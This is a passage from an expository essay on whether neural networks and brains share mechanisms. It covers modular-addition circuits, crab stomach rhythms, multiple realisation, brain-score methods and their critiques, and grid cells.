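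*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the idea to other groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The proposed algorithm turns each operation into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and scores the possible answers by a quantity that is highest for the right one. Each group has several suitable families of matrices. In the paper's main network, two families accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and discarding the rest of the output reduced the error on new examples by 70%.

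Chughtai and colleagues distinguished strong universality, in which similarly trained networks develop the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which the networks follow the same principles but implement them differently. They concluded that their evidence supported only weak universality, because which matrix families the networks learned, how many, and in what order varied from run to run.

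Even the common principle soon came into doubt. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks trained on reorderings of five and six objects and described a different algorithm, which breaks the problem down using smaller groups inside the full group. Two teams had thus described different algorithms for networks trained on the same task. Some of the apparent variety of mechanisms may therefore come from the analysis, since a description can account for most of a network's output and still be wrong about how the network produces it.

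*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported a second algorithm for modular addition. The Pizza algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but it then averages their positions. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre, which runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Every other pair that adds up to 1 on the clock, such as 6 and 7, has its midpoint on the same line. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

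This fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the answers are 10 and 8. Near-opposite pairs are also difficult, because their midpoints lie close to the centre, where the lines meet. In the formula for the scores, this appears as an extra factor:

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

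The factor is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. The operations also differ, since Clock has to multiply its inputs, whereas Pizza needs only averages and absolute values.

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that added numbers modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and the other had fixed attention, the part of a transformer that normally adjusts how much each input contributes. The network with fixed attention had the signature of Pizza. When the researchers kept only one circle from its number representations, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4%, presumably because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The standard network was 100% accurate with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b. Other networks ran both algorithms at once.

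Later work has made the contrast less clear. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime such as 59 has no factors to use in this way, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of values near each other on its circle, and a few such sets overlap in a single value. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute these sets very differently.

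Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the circuits differ in any important way. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network from Zhong and colleagues and examined all the hidden units that shared a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in those units' inputs, and the points formed the disc expected of a Pizza circuit. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. However, a network that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which takes four dimensions. They count this as the same class of mechanism because the disc is a flattened projection of the torus, but by a stricter standard the torus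 would count as a second mechanism.

The measurements are still hard to interpret. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses Zhong and colleagues' test of how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b. Their Clock network scored 0.85 and their Pizza network 0.17, while the newer networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990. That looks like Clock, but the test measures outputs, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the first hidden layer, and their torus networks also had outputs that depended little on a − b. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also reports that Clock's formulas account for 81% of the variance in artificial data generated by Pizza, so a good fit alone cannot distinguish the two.

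Modular addition is therefore no longer a clean example of one task with two algorithms, but it doesn't show that networks converge on a single mechanism either. A network that adds modulo 59 can use any of 29 different frequencies, and there are 3,654 ways to pick three of them. Two networks that use different frequencies count as having the same mechanism only if the description of the mechanism leaves out the frequencies.

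*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a similar case, in which three small transformers learned another simple task, predicting a process that moves at random among four states. Their weights differed substantially, but each transformer's activity contained a three-dimensional core that was necessary and sufficient for the task, and the cores carried almost exactly the same information. Part of this agreement may arise simply because any correct prediction consists of four probabilities that sum to one, and so contains three independent numbers.

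### The crab's stomach rhythm

Biological circuits can also perform the same function in different ways. In crabs and lobsters, a small group of neurons drives stomach muscles with a repeating pattern called the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts one after another. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a model of this circuit with three cells and seven synapses, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. About 450,000 versions, or roughly 2%, met the criteria for a normal pyloric rhythm, and some with widely different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

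However, about 98% of the combinations failed. Some changes also matter more than others. A later modelling study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, found that circuits tolerate changes in synaptic conductances better than changes in the conductances of the cells' own ion channels ("intrinsic" conductances). Many settings can lead to the same result because a circuit has many adjustable properties, while a few features are enough to describe the rhythm. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls the hidden differences "cryptic" and notes that disturbing a circuit can reveal them.

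Whether these circuits have different mechanisms is debatable. They clearly differ in their ion channels and synaptic strengths. At a coarser level, many of them work the same way, with a few cells inhibiting one another and taking turns to fire. If researchers found such a circuit in an artificial network, they could reasonably claim that it had the same mechanism at the coarser level, but they could not infer the synaptic strengths in any particular crab.

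### Multiple realisation

Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1960s. Hilary Putnam (1967) argued that if an octopus feels pain as a mammal does, despite having a very different nervous system, pain cannot be identical to one particular kind of physical state. He proposed that mental states are functional states, which different materials can realise. Jerry Fodor, in *Special Sciences* (1974), extended the argument to sciences other than psychology. Economic laws apply to money whether it consists of coins, notes or shells, and nobody expects a single physical description to fit all three.

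If Putnam and Fodor are right, physical differences between brains and computers are no objection to a universal law of intelligence, as long as the law concerns functions. But anyone who uses multiple realisation to set aside those differences cannot then treat a shared function as evidence that the details match.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) objected that the usual examples rely on a double standard. Philosophers describe pain or hunger coarsely enough that people and octopuses seem alike, but describe their brain states in enough detail that they seem different. If the brain states are described just as coarsely, they may also match. Neuroscientists routinely identify corresponding brain areas in different species, even though those areas differ in many details.

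Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), add that many differences are irrelevant. A red corkscrew and a blue one, for example, remove corks in the same way. Differences count as multiple realisation only if they affect how the systems do the job they have in common. By this test, Clock and Pizza would qualify if one actually multiplied and the other averaged. Split and Merged qualify because they add at different stages. Two crab circuits that differ only in the strength of a few synapses may be more like the two corkscrews, doing the same job in the same way.

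David Kaplan and Carl Craver (2011) argue that a model explains how a brain does something only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among its variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. The model may leave out details, but predicting behaviour accurately is not enough. On this view, Split would be a poor explanation of a brain circuit built like Merged, even though it would predict the circuit's output perfectly.

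Their requirement needs a limit on how exact the correspondence must be. If a model had to match every synaptic strength, one healthy crab would fail as a model of another. A more reasonable standard is that a model should resemble a brain about as closely as different individuals' brains resemble each other, which Yamins and Nayebi discuss in the 2026 paper described below.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

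In *Explanatory models in neuroscience, part 2*, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins (2024) reply to worries about multiple realisation with what they call the contravariance principle. They argue that there are fewer ways to do a harder task, so two systems that succeed at it are more likely to be alike. Almost any network can tell black images from white ones, but far fewer can recognise thousands of kinds of object from any angle, so two that can may have much more in common internally.

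Cao and Yamins argued for the principle informally, and Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of it in *Contravariance Theory*. They assume that a linear map relates one network's activity to the other's in two successive layers. Their proof for the most common type of unit uses the bend in the unit's graph, where the input crosses a threshold and the output begins to rise from zero. A linear map that loses no information cannot erase a bend. If the bends affect the next layer, both networks must bend in the same places, and this pairs up individual units. The fraction of units with a partner is then at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of bends that any such network needs there to do the task. For instance, if a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80 bends, at least 80% of the units must have partners.

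A second theorem is that if two networks match at the last layer, and every layer is minimal (roughly, has no redundant units), then their earlier layers match too. There are exceptions, but weights chosen at random have zero probability of being one. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

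The conditions are demanding. Yamins and Nayebi say it is still unknown how close real networks and brains are to minimal, although they speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. Training also does not choose weights at random, so it could in principle favour the exceptions. Comparing a network with a brain further requires that both solve the same task, and it is not obvious that a network trained to label photographs has the same task as an animal's visual system.

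Split and Merged fit the principle well. Addition is a very easy task, and Split is not minimal, because one hidden unit would be enough. A network with only one hidden unit must use it to compute a multiple of x₁ + x₂, so the minimal solutions differ only in scale.

Modular addition fits less well. Two networks with entirely different frequencies can both answer every question correctly, but no linear map turns the output scores of one into those of the other. The second theorem does not apply, because it requires a match in the last layer, whereas a correct answer requires only that the right number gets the highest score. Modular addition may be too easy to test the principle, but a defender who argues this needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on whether the solutions turned out alike. Otherwise, the defender could dismiss any failure to converge by calling the task easy.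 The number m could be such a measure, though Yamins and Nayebi leave estimating it for real tasks to future work.

The crab simulations are a rough test, but they suggest that stricter requirements can make circuits behave much more uniformly while leaving many of their parameters free to vary. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes two sets of simulated circuits. Those in one set had to meet general criteria for a pyloric rhythm, and they produced eight different orders of firing. Those in the other set also had to match the timing of real rhythms, and they all fired in the same order, yet seven of their 15 parameters still covered more than 94% of the range allowed. A real circuit must also keep working as conditions in the animal change, which may rule out more combinations of parameters.

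Some direct evidence also supports the principle. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks (networks whose activity feeds back into itself) on easier and harder tasks. On harder tasks, the activity of separately trained networks unfolded more similarly over time, but their weights were less alike. But the principle assumes networks of a fixed size, and engineers usually give harder tasks to larger networks, which have more room for alternative solutions.

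Harder tasks may well be better places to look for a common mechanism, but a task's difficulty alone does not show that one exists. The smaller set of solutions to a harder task could still include several quite different kinds.

### From functional analogy to mechanistic identity

Anyone who claims that a network and a brain share a mechanism should first say at what level of detail. Four checks can then support or refute the claim.

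- **Matched parts:** Each part of the proposed mechanism should have a counterpart in the other system, as Kaplan and Craver require. If the evidence is a linear fit, researchers should test it in both directions, since Split predicts Merged but Merged does not predict Split.
- **Matched operations:** The parts should carry out the same steps in the same arrangement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tests for this using explicit programs. Two networks share an interpretation if one program captures the causal structure of both, and they can do so even if one has two layers and the other six.
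- **Matched failures:** The systems should go wrong on the same inputs, including inputs outside the range where both normally succeed. Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers, for example, and Clock does not. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), the difference between the algorithms shows up on lists longer than those used in training.
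- **Matched effects of intervention:** Disturbing corresponding parts should have corresponding effects. In networks of rhythmically active cells, for instance, a brief injection of current shifts the timing of the rhythm, and the size of the shift can reveal connection strengths that the undisturbed rhythm hides. This check is the hardest to carry out on people, because the available interventions are so broad.

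## Predicting and controlling brain responses with artificial networks

Researchers who compare a network with a brain usually begin by fitting an *encoding model*, a mapping that predicts brain recordings from the network's activations. They then check its predictions on recordings they left out of the fitting. Many papers call the resulting number a brain score. High brain scores are a large part of the case that networks and brains process images and language in the same way.

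### How to calculate a brain score

Suppose researchers want to compare a language model with the regions of the human brain that respond to language. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. People read a few hundred sentences in a scanner, and the researchers feed the same sentences to the model.
2. For each sentence, the researchers note the activations x₁, …, x_d of one layer and the response y of each voxel, a small cube of tissue in the scan.
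3. Using most of the sentences, they find weights w₁, …, w_d for which w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d comes close to y.
4. They use these weights to predict the responses to the remaining sentences, and correlate the predictions with what the scanner recorded.
5. They divide this correlation by the *noise ceiling*, the best correlation that any model could reach.

They repeat this for every voxel and every layer, and typically report the average over voxels for the best layer.

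The third step is delicate. One layer of GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, has 1,600 activations, while some well-known datasets contain only a few hundred sentences. With more weights than sentences, countless sets of weights fit the responses perfectly, noise included, and most of them predict new sentences badly. Regularised regression limits the problem by penalising large weights. Its most common form, ridge regression, minimises

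Σ(y − w₁x₁ − … − w_dx_d)² + λ(w₁² + … + w_d²),

where the first sum runs over the sentences and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers should choose λ by trying several values on part of the fitting data, so that the test sentences play no role in the choice.

The noise ceiling is necessary because a person's brain responds somewhat differently each time they read the same sentence. Suppose the responses to two readings of the same sentences correlate at 0.36. If the noise in the two readings is independent, 36% of the variance comes from the sentences and the rest is noise. Even a model that matched the sentence-driven part exactly would correlate with a single reading at only √0.36 = 0.60. An encoding model that reaches 0.42 therefore scores 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. Some papers square the correlations, which means this model explains 0.70² = 49% of the explainable variance. When the ceiling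 is 0.32, even a model with a perfect score explains only about a tenth of the raw variance.

*Representational similarity analysis* requires no fitting. For every pair of stimuli, researchers measure how different the two patterns of activity are, first in the network and then in the brain. This gives a table of distances for each system, and the score is the correlation between the two tables. Suppose a network's distances are 0.2 between a cat and a dog, 0.9 between the cat and a car, and 0.7 between the dog and the car, and the brain's are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Both sets of distances have the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. The method works for systems of any size, but it does not identify which units carry the information. It can also give a different result from an encoding model. For example, Split predicted Merged perfectly, even though the distances between the same inputs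 were quite different in the two networks.

### The founding results in vision and language

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues showed two macaques 5,760 images, each for a tenth of a second. The images showed objects from eight categories, at varied positions, sizes and angles, against unrelated backgrounds. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last in a series of areas that primates use to recognise objects, and from 128 sites in V4, the main source of IT's input.

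The team then generated nearly 6,000 small convolutional networks and measured how well each sorted the images and how well it predicted the IT recordings. Among networks with randomly chosen designs, the two measures correlated at 0.55. Among networks optimised for sorting, they correlated at 0.78, although the optimisation used no brain data. A larger network with four layers, optimised on different images, matched human accuracy. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and its third layer predicted 51.7% in V4.

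Yamins and colleagues tested whether category information alone could predict IT as well as their network did, since many cells there prefer certain categories. A hypothetical model with perfect access to the category labels predicted IT significantly less well and explained essentially none of the variance in V4. The researchers concluded that the task and the layered design together had produced the match, and that neither was enough alone. This is an argument for the third scope of claim, about every system that solves a given task under given constraints.

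In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) applied the method to language by comparing 43 models with three sets of brain recordings: scans of people reading short passages, recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface while patients read single sentences, and scans of people listening to stories. GPT2-XL scored close to 100% of the noise ceiling on the first two and 32% on the stories. Across models, brain scores correlated at 0.44 with how well a model predicted the next word, but not with how well it did on other language tasks, such as judging grammaticality. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain".

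They were surprised that models with random weights also did fairly well. GPT2-XL scored about 51% on average before training. They suggested that the transformer architecture might by itself produce representations that begin to resemble the brain's, much as evolution may have given the human cortex a structure that makes language easy to learn.

### Simple explanations for high language scores

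Several findings about language turned out to depend on how the researchers divided the data. Brain recordings drift slowly, so responses recorded close together in time tend to be similar regardless of what the person is reading. Schrimpf and colleagues randomly assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets, which put sentences from the same passage into both. A model can then score well just by having similar activations for neighbouring sentences.

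Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, built a baseline that does only this. It assigns similar patterns to sentences from the same passage and unrelated patterns to sentences from different passages, and contains no information about the words. With random assignment, the baseline predicted the brain recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. It also accounted for most of what GPT2-XL had predicted:

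| Recordings | People | Noise ceiling | Original score of GPT2-XL | Share of GPT2-XL's predictions that the baseline explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans, reading passages | 10 | 0.32 | about 100% | over 80% |
| Electrodes, reading sentences | 5 | 0.17 | about 100% | over 50% |
| Scans, listening to stories | 5 | 0.20 | 32% | nearly 100% |

When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages instead, the baseline's score necessarily fell to zero, because it has no information about new passages. GPT2-XL's score also fell, but stayed significantly above the baseline's. The choice of method also changed which layers of the model looked most like the brain. On the passages, the scores of GPT2-XL's 48 layers under the two methods correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, so the layers that did best under one method tended to do worst under the other.

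Some of the differences between models also disappeared. Schrimpf and colleagues had found that models that predict the next word from the preceding ones, such as GPT2-XL, matched the brain better than models that fill in a missing word using the text on both sides. Hadidi and colleagues found that models like GPT2-XL had no consistent advantage over the fill-in models or over recurrent networks, which are non-transformer models that read one word at a time. But they confirmed that models sensitive to context do better than *static word embeddings*, which represent a word by the same list of numbers wherever it appears.

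The scores of untrained models have a similarly simple explanation. On these datasets, the position of a word or sentence and the rate at which words arrive fully account for them. For trained models, Feghhi, Hadidi and Song (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found that sentence length, sentence position and static word embeddings explained most of the scores on one dataset. Representations of word senses and sentence structure explained a little more. These scores therefore reflect real properties of language, but mostly not the contextual processing that distinguishes a large language model from static word embeddings.

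The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase agreed with the criticism of random assignment when he reviewed an earlier version of the paper by Hadidi and colleagues. But in *Open reviews* (2025) he warned against applying it to the whole field. Most studies he checked had held out continuous stretches of data, though he acknowledged that his selection was biased towards work he knew. He pointed out that the three datasets are small and rather unnatural. The link between brain scores and next-word prediction appears in larger ones, including recordings from about 100 people in scanners and 95 people with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The published version of the critique says that many studies avoid these problems.

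Even where the link holds, it does not show that the brain is trying to predict words. Antonello and Huth, in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024), offer another explanation. A model that learns to predict words must pick up many features of language, such as grammar and topic, and these may be useful for almost any linguistic task. The brain could use the same features to understand language without trying to predict words. This also explains why better word predictors tend to match the brain better, so we can't choose between the two explanations from that correlation alone.

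### Different networks, similar scores

A high score can identify how the brain processes images only if networks that process them differently get different scores. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, using 224 vision models chosen to let the researchers vary one property at a time. The preprint, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, reports that convolutional networks and transformers predicted human brain scans almost equally well when other factors were the same. The same was true of networks trained only on images and networks trained to match images with text.

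Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, whereas vision transformers cut the image into patches and combine information from any patch with any other. If both score about the same, we cannot use the score to determine which one the visual system resembles more. The two designs may learn nearly the same thing, or a linear map with thousands of adjustable weights may be able to find something useful in either.

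A stricter test partly separates these possibilities. Each brain area responds more like some areas than others, e.g. it may respond much like its neighbour and quite unlike an area that responds most strongly to faces. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) tests whether a layer that matches one area also has that area's pattern of resemblance to the rest. On scans of people watching short videos, a wide range of vision models looked equivalent by the usual scores. The patterns of resemblance were highly stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. A layer can therefore predict an area's responses well without sharing that area's relationships to other areas.

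Brain scores can still help distinguish models, however. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* examined how networks represent lighting, background, viewpoint and an object's pose. In a factorised representation, each of these changes the activity along its own directions, separate from those that encode what the object is. Across 12 datasets from monkeys and people, the models that best matched the data tended to be the most factorised. Insensitivity to lighting and the other factors was a less consistent sign of a good match. Here the scores tracked a specific property, factorisation, that leads to further predictions.

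Bowers and colleagues object to the benchmarks as well as the flexibility of the mapping. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), they argue that benchmarks made of ordinary photographs cannot show why a prediction succeeds. In photographs, for instance, things shaped like elephants usually also have elephant skin, so a network that relied on texture could predict responses in a brain area that relied on shape. Psychology experiments address this problem by changing one factor and holding the others fixed, and Bowers and colleagues argue that deep networks account for few of the results of such experiments.

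The journal published many replies alongside the article. Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of particular networks is a reason to build and test others. DiCarlo and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop the benchmarks, proposed adding the psychological experiments to a common set of tests. They also asked critics to produce models that take actual images as input, so that all the theories could be tested on the same data.

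These replies are good reasons to continue the research, but they do not justify inferring shared mechanisms from high scores. If networks are a language for hypotheses, researchers need to know which hypothesis the data favour, and the standard scores often cannot distinguish between them. Adding controlled experiments to the benchmarks would address the criticism more directly, because a network that relied on texture would fail them.

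### Using animals as the standard

One difficulty is deciding how flexible the mapping between a network and a brain should be. As with the crabs, we can't expect an exact match, since estimates of the number of neurons in the human neocortex differ between individuals by up to a factor of two. But with a flexible enough mapping, almost any two systems would match, because the mapping itself could create the resemblance.

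*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2025) proposes a standard that does not depend on the researcher's taste. It uses the *inter-animal transform class*, the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses from another's, in the same brain area, as accurately as possible. A model passes if these mappings predict an animal's responses from the model's, and the model's from the animal's, as accurately as they predict one animal's from another's.

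Thobani and colleagues first tried this on artificial "animals", which were copies of one vision network trained from different random weights and with the images in different orders. A linear map between copies predicted the activations in the middle layers only moderately well, because of the last step each unit performs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, then outputs f(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The sums z were almost linearly related across copies, but applying f disrupted this relationship. The sums in the next layer were again almost linearly related. The researchers compare this repeated divergence and realignment to a zip.

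This suggested a better mapping. To predict the activations y of one copy from the activations x of another, one undoes f, applies a linear map W and then applies f again:

y ≈ f(W f⁻¹(x)).

The new mapping predicted the other copies much better than a linear map did, and nearly as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million responses. It also distinguished layers better. Thobani and colleagues measured this with the score (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same layer in different copies, and b is the average dissimilarity between responses from different layers.

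A stricter mapping need not do better here, as some invented numbers illustrate. If a good mapping gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the score is 0.75. An overly strict mapping makes everything look different, even the same layer in two copies, so a might be 0.7 and b 0.9, for a score of 0.22. An overly flexible mapping makes everything look alike, so a might be 0.15 and b 0.40, for a score of 0.63. In the actual tests, a method that paired individual units did worse than the new mapping at both prediction and telling layers apart. The seven-layer network blurred the differences between layers.

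The results for real animals were similar but less clear. In recordings from 31 mice that viewed 118 stimuli, an approximate version of the new mapping predicted one mouse's responses from those of the others better than a linear map did. In human scans for 1,000 photographs, ridge regression did best, perhaps because each voxel pools too many cells for the effect of f to be visible. Pairing individual units performed poorly in both species, as before.

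The requirement to map in both directions matters a good deal. Thobani and colleagues tested a network whose units lie on a sheet and are trained to respond like their neighbours, as cells in the cortex often do. This network predicted human scans about as well as networks without the sheet, but the scans predicted its activations clearly better than theirs. As with Split and Merged, only the second direction reveals a network's surplus features.

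This is the strongest method so far for judging a match, because it replaces an arbitrary standard with the variation among real brains. But the researchers compared just a few candidate mappings, so they have an estimate of the right class. They also note that recording only some of an area's neurons could make the second direction look worse than it is. If the brain has a feature but none of the recorded cells carries it, the network's version of that feature will seem to have no counterpart in the brain.

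Finding what brains have in common can also improve prediction. *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment* (2025) combined electrode recordings from eight people who listened to the same 30-minute podcast, and estimated the signals that all eight listeners shared. Language models predicted these shared signals substantially better than they predicted the separate recordings. Some of what an encoding model misses may therefore be noise or a peculiarity of one person's brain, which a general theory of language would not have to explain.

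### Stimuli that a model chooses

In the studies above, researchers chose the stimuli without using the models. A harder test of an encoding model is to use it to find stimuli that should have an extreme effect, then check whether they do. This approach also helps with an old problem. As *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) explains, researchers must show an area its best stimulus to discover what it responds to, but they can't recognise that stimulus until they have shown it. A model can search through far more candidates than a person could view in a scanner.

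Schrimpf and colleagues suggested doing this for language, and Tuckute and colleagues did it in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024). They scanned five people reading 1,000 varied sentences and fitted an encoding model based on GPT2-XL. They then used the model to select, from about 1.8 million other sentences, those predicted to produce the strongest and weakest responses in the language network, the set of brain regions that respond to language. In new participants, the network responded strongly to the "drive" sentences and weakly to the "suppress" sentences, as predicted.

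The encoding model had to predict how unusual sentences would affect people whose brain data had not been used to fit it. This is a much harder test than predicting more responses of the same kind from the same people. The experiment also showed that the strength of the brain's response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. Plain, predictable sentences produced little activity, whereas odd but still partly meaningful ones produced a lot.

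That finding also limits what the experiment implies about mechanisms. If surprise and grammatical form explain most of the effect, then any model that tracks both would select similar sentences, regardless of its internal workings. The experimenters changed what people read, but did not compare the effects of disturbing part of the brain with those of disturbing the corresponding part of GPT2-XL. Their success shows that an encoding model can be useful for controlling a brain response, even if it does not reproduce the mechanism behind that response.

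Feather and colleagues (2023) instead used models to look for disagreements, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In colour vision, metamers are mixtures of light that look identical despite having different wavelengths. To make a *model metamer*, researchers record the activations of one layer of a model in response to a natural image, such as a photo of a dog. They then gradually change the pixels of a random-noise image until it produces nearly the same activations in that layer, and therefore in the layers after it.

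If a network ignores the same differences as people do, people should recognise its metamers, which are artificial inputs made to produce nearly the same responses in the network as a natural image or sound. People often could not recognise metamers made from late layers at all, in models of both vision and hearing, whether or not the networks were trained with labels. Training networks to resist small malicious changes to their inputs made the metamers easier to recognise, but a gap between networks and people remained. Other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers too, so many of the differences that a network ignores are peculiar to it and have little to do with the task.

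Metamers are the reverse of the altered panda, where the network reacts to a change that people don't notice. Both kinds of failure are hard to detect with ordinary photographs, which rarely include such images. Feather and colleagues found that a network's standard brain scores poorly predicted how recognisable its metamers were. A model that fails on these images may still be adequate if it is meant only to predict responses to normal scenes, because people never meet such images outside a laboratory. But two systems with the same mechanism should treat the strange images alike as well.

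More tests of this sort are becoming possible. Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, have released high-resolution brain scans of people viewing artificial images that are quite unlike the photographs researchers normally use to fit encoding models. Researchers can use these scans to test whether a mapping that works for photographs also works for other images, and whether models that predict responses to photographs equally well differ in accuracy on those images.

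Other recent work alters the model rather than the stimulus. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models trained to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well on the same text. These models became worse at a range of linguistic tests, especially those involving meaning and syntax, and the paper concludes that alignment with the brain is crucial for strong linguistic performance. A more modest reading fits the result equally well. Brain recordings contain information about grammar and meaning, so training a model to lose whatever helps it predict those recordings will tend to remove its own information about both, even if the model and the brain process this information by completely different means.

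Such experiments are still worth doing because they at least let researchers change something and observe the consequences. The Transmitter essay *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) recommends treating AI models in general as organisms that researchers can perturb and evolve, because nobody built them to explain the brain.

### What a good score supports

The narrowest claim is about one network and the people whose brains the researchers recorded. A good score on properly separated test data shows that the network's activations contain information about the stimuli that also affects the recordings, and that a linear map can extract it. Controls are needed to tell whether this information is about syntax or merely about sentence length. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) applied strict controls to several language models' representations. None of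 the representations passed, and the controls explained the apparent successes. This is a single preprint, and the outcome depends on how strict one thinks the tests should be, but it shows how little of a prediction score may remain after accounting for simpler explanations.

Similar scores across a family of networks suggest that something the networks share matches the brain, though it may be only a small part of their activity. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that most dimensions of activity in vision networks are specific to one network and absent from the brain, but that a subset recurs across networks and in people.

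Claims about every system that solves a given task need evidence that the task itself produces the resemblance between networks and brains. In 2014, networks that were better at object recognition also tended to predict IT responses better, and the control with category labels strengthened this evidence. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* also found an effect of training in human vision. A trained network predicted responses in the areas selective for faces, bodies and places far better than the same network with random weights. But in tests of hundreds of newer vision models, larger models kept getting closer to human behaviour while their accuracy at predicting neural responses levelled off. Better task performance therefore no longer reliably makes a network a better model of the visual system.

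In language, it is hard to tell whether a model resembles the brain because of its task or because of its training data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* argues that the correlations between models and brains do not result merely from having so many activations to choose from. The correlations persist when researchers reduce the number of dimensions or use other measures of similarity, and they occur only in models trained on human language. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it is also what one would expect if the models had acquired the resemblance from text that people wrote. It gives no sign that a system with another kind of language would come to resemble human brains.

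Brain scores can provide very little evidence about intelligent systems in general, because the recordings come from people, macaques and mice, whose visual systems share a common ancestry.

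## Brain-like cells that appear in trained networks

A brain score combines many activations, and quite different networks can get the same score. A single unit that behaves like a known type of neuron seems like more specific evidence. Researchers train a network on a task that an animal also performs, inspect its units, and find some that respond like certain cells in the animal. Many then conclude that animals have these cells because they are a good way, or the only good way, to do the task. Edge detectors in networks trained on photographs are a familiar example, but researchers have argued most about grid cells.

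The conclusion follows only if the task produced the units. If they appeared because of some other choice the researchers made, such as the required format of the network's answers, the brain may have similar cells for a different reason.

### Grid cells and path integration

An animal that walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north can head straight back to its starting point, 5 metres away, without seeing any landmarks, provided that it has kept track of its own movements. This is path integration. At each moment the animal adds its latest movement to its previous estimate of where it is:

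new position = old position + velocity × time.

Grid cells, which experimenters first described in 2005, are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each one fires whenever the animal is at a corner of an imaginary lattice of equilateral triangles covering the floor, so a map of its activity shows a hexagonal pattern of spots. Grid cells come in modules. All the cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, and differ only in how far their lattice is shifted. A rat has a handful of modules with different spacings. *Conjunctive* cells fire on the same kind of lattice, but only when the animal is heading in a particular direction. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, fire at one or several seemingly random locations.

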